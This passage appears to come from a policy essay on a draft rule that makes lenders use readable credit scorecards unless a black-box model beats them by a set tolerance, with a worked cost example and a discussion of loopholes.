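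The easiest way around the list of permitted models is to use an opaque score as an input. Zhang points out that the retailer could use a one-line rule to mail everyone for whom a black box predicts a large enough effect. A lender could likewise write "refuse if the risk score is above 9 percent". To prevent this, the regulator could require every input to be a recorded fact that the applicant can look up and dispute, and treat any predicted input as part of the model. This would exclude most credit bureau scores, which could reduce accuracy. In Blattner and colleagues' data, one such score achieved an AUC of 0.843 on its own. The regulator could instead accept a bureau's score if the bureau's own model meets the clause.

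Rule counts tend to grow because managers add a rule after every bad quarter and seldom remove one. A lender can also pack ten conditions into one rule, or divide its customers into 50 segments and give each a short table. The draft therefore limits the conditions in a rule and counts the lines of all tables together, including policy rules. A public register of versions would show any growth. Once the model has 50 lines, each new line must replace an old one.

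The limit could instead apply to the rules behind a single refusal. Rudin gives the example of a model made of separate reasons, such as "at least four bad past accounts", any one of which is enough for a refusal. Limiting the rules per refusal would suit applicants but could leave an auditor with hundreds of rules to check. Zhang sets a limit of five clauses because longer sentences are hard to follow in conversation. A reading test with loan officers and applicants would be a better basis for the limit than either author's judgement or the draft's figure of 50.

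The lender has a motive to tune its black box carefully and the competing readable model badly. Rudin sees the same problem in research, where journals and conferences often reject papers that report small gains, so researchers put less effort into the methods they hope to beat. The best check is to let outsiders submit readable models and to pay the winner from a testing fee charged to the lender. The tester can run every program itself, so borrowers' records stay private. Rudin would base this on NIST, the US standards agency, which already tests face recognition programs from any developer.

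Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2024), in *Regulating Algorithms*, distinguish the stage that a rule governs from the stage at which the regulator checks compliance. Each can come before training, between training and deployment, or after deployment. The draft requires a check of the finished model before deployment, because with a later check, a model that fails could already have been used for loan decisions for years. The review after three years also compares the model with real results. Defaults take about two years to appear, which leaves a year for the new test.

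A black box could also pass by luck if it is submitted repeatedly. If the lower end of a 95 percent interval has to exceed the $25 tolerance, a black box whose true advantage is exactly $25 has about a 2.5 percent chance of passing one test and about a 40 percent chance of passing at least once in 20 independent attempts. The tester should accept one submission a year and set the costs of each kind of error in advance.

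A lender could exploit the exemption for raw data by having a neural network read bank statements and produce a "fact" called "financial stability". To check for this, the tester can give the same statements to two trained people and see whether they reach the same value. They would agree on the number of months the account ran empty, but probably not on financial stability.

### One lender under the clause

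Suppose a lender with 100,000 applications a year wants to keep its black box and submits its own scorecard as the rival. The tester uses 20,000 recent loans, 2,000 of which defaulted. An outside team submits a better scorecard that includes a credit bureau's score, and a second version without that score. As in the earlier examples, accepting a defaulter costs $10,000 and refusing a good borrower costs $1,000.

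| Model | Defaulters accepted | Good borrowers refused | Total cost | Extra cost per application, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 700 | 4,500 | $11.5 million | none |
| Lender's scorecard | 800 | 4,900 | $12.9 million | $70 ($53 to $87) |
| Outside scorecard | 720 | 4,600 | $11.8 million | $15 ($1 to $29) |
| Outside scorecard without the bureau's score | 780 | 4,700 | $12.5 million | $50 ($34 to $66) |

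The intervals depend on how often the models disagree. The outside scorecard and the black box disagree about 200 defaulters and 900 good borrowers, so the standard error of the cost difference is

√(200 × 10,000² + 900 × 1,000²) = $145,000,

or about $7 per application. The lender's scorecard disagrees with the black box about 300 defaulters and 1,400 good borrowers, and the version without the bureau's score about 270 and 1,200.

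If the lender could choose the rival, its black box would pass, because even the low estimate of $53 is above the $25 tolerance. It fails against the outside scorecard if the bureau's own model meets the clause. The lender must then switch to a scorecard, at an estimated cost of $1.5 million a year. If new applicants resemble past borrowers, it will accept 100 more defaulters a year and refuse 500 more good borrowers, so the requirement harms those borrowers too. It will refuse about 29,400 people a year in all, so the requirement costs it $51 per refused applicant, who can recompute and challenge the decision. If the regulator catches one violator in ten, the fine has to exceed $15 million for each year of violation, or the lender would save money by keeping the black box.

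The burden of proof matters as much as the tolerance. If the tolerance were $10, the black box would still fail this test, because its advantage could be as small as $1. With 200,000 test loans and the same proportions, the interval would shrink to between $10.50 and $19.50, and the black box would pass. Large lenders could therefore keep models that small lenders would have to give up for lack of data. If the regulator instead had to prove that the scorecard was good enough, small lenders' black boxes would be the hardest to challenge.

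If the bureau's model doesn't meet the clause, the best permitted scorecard costs $50 more per application, so the lender may keep its black box. A stricter definition of a readable model can thus leave more decisions to black boxes, so a regulator should run the comparison under several definitions before writing one into law.
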